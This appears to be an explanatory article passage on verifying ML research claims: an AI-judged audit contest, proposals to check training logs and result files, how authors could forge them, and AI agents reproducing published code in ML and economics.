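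A user replying to a forum post by ProCreations, who came second, analysed the public records and found 405 claims that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and refuted in another. One was a mathematical claim about values of a quantity α up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested exactly 2/3 and found that the claim failed. A rival tested smaller values, where it held, and dismissed a failure at 0.66 as a calculation that had not yet settled. The judge accepted both logbooks because each verdict fitted the evidence in that logbook. A person comparing the two would have seen that the test at 2/3 was better.

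### Checking logs and result files

Hicsonmez and colleagues doubt that conferences will ever make code compulsory, so they propose two checks that don't require it.

Authors would submit the logs of their main experiments with the paper. Most already record them with free tools. The logs show the size of the dataset and the model, processor use, and how the error changed during training. Reviewers would check that the logs match the paper. If a paper says that a model was trained ten times on each of 50,000 images, in batches of 100, the log should show 5,000 training steps. A log with 8,000 steps would suggest more data or more training than the paper reports.

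Authors would also submit the model's outputs, the correct answers and the program that calculates the score, preferably in an online notebook that runs without installation. A reviewer would read the program, check that no difficult examples were missing, run the program and compare the resulting score with the one in the paper. Five experienced reviewers tried this on two sample notebooks. The short one took about 5 minutes on average, and the long one took between 45 minutes and an hour.

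The conference would publish a rating of consistent, inconclusive, inconsistent or unavailable beside each paper. Authors could ask for an exemption if, for example, the paper was theoretical or the data was private. Someone would also check before the conference that any promised repository contained the software, because some repositories still read "code coming soon" more than a year later.

This would suit a company that withholds its weights, since the logs and outputs don't have to reveal a new design. It would catch honest mistakes, such as a wrong number in a table or a bug in the scoring. A dishonest author could get past it quite easily. To fake a score of 85%, they could copy the correct answers into the result file and change 15% of them. They could also write a false log, or use a real one from a model that had trained on the test questions. Hicsonmez and colleagues concede most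 of this. They claim only that cheating would become a little harder, and less forgivable if caught, because the author would have to forge a file rather than just misreport a number.

To rule out a forged result file, a conference would need access to the model. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe a secure third-party server that would run private code and report the score, but they think it would be too expensive and complicated to set up soon. Reviewers could instead send a few new test examples and ask for the model's outputs. This would be cheaper but only a partial defence, because the authors could still produce those outputs by hand or with another model.

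### Whether automation makes code cheaper to demand

Agents considerably weaken the usual objection to requiring code, which is that somebody has to read it. A reviewer may have an evening for a program that took months to write, and volunteers already struggle with the number of papers. In the audit by Iversen and colleagues, an agent reported 609 discrepancies in 87 papers, citing the exact lines involved. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% incorrect, and 10% either incorrect or trivial. A reviewer can check seven such findings, the average per paper, in far less time than it would take to find them. However, these figures don't measure how many problems the agent missed.

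Economics offers a larger example, because many of its journals publish the data and code behind each article. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a language model re-run the material for 4,452 articles in five journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. A discrepancy can be as small as a wrong digit, so this doesn't mean that 78% of the conclusions are false. (Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.) Without the journals' rules, the researchers would have had to ask thousands of authors for their files.

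Cheap AI agents make published code more useful, because many more people can afford to use it. This holds even as agents get better at writing programs from the paper alone. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) describes Faraday, an agent with 27 billion weights that did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at replicating papers it had not seen in training. Paper2Code, an earlier system that generates code from papers, scored about 45% on a public benchmark. When such an agent fails, the fault may lie with the paper or with the agent. With the original code, the agent can run both programs and find the step where they diverge.

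Agents don't make large training runs cheaper, so a conference still couldn't repeat the $2.75 million run behind Olmo 3. In such cases, the weights matter more than the training code, because an agent with the weights can re-run the evaluations for the price of inference. Agents also don't make companies less secretive, and may make them more so, since a conference that sent private code to an outside AI service could leak it. Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that organisers run a secure model instead.

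A conference could therefore require code for review from everyone who reports an experiment, let an agent examine it, and ask a person to check the agent's findings. Authors with a good reason could keep the code confidential after publication, as *Nature*'s policy allows. As a rough guide to the price, the contest budgeted $20 each for 750 people, which is $15,000, or about $7 for each of the 2,226 papers, though participants also paid for their agents and any further computing. Conferences would still need to pay for larger experiments and find people to settle conflicting verdicts, but reviewers' lack of time to read code would no longer be a reason to refuse the whole idea.
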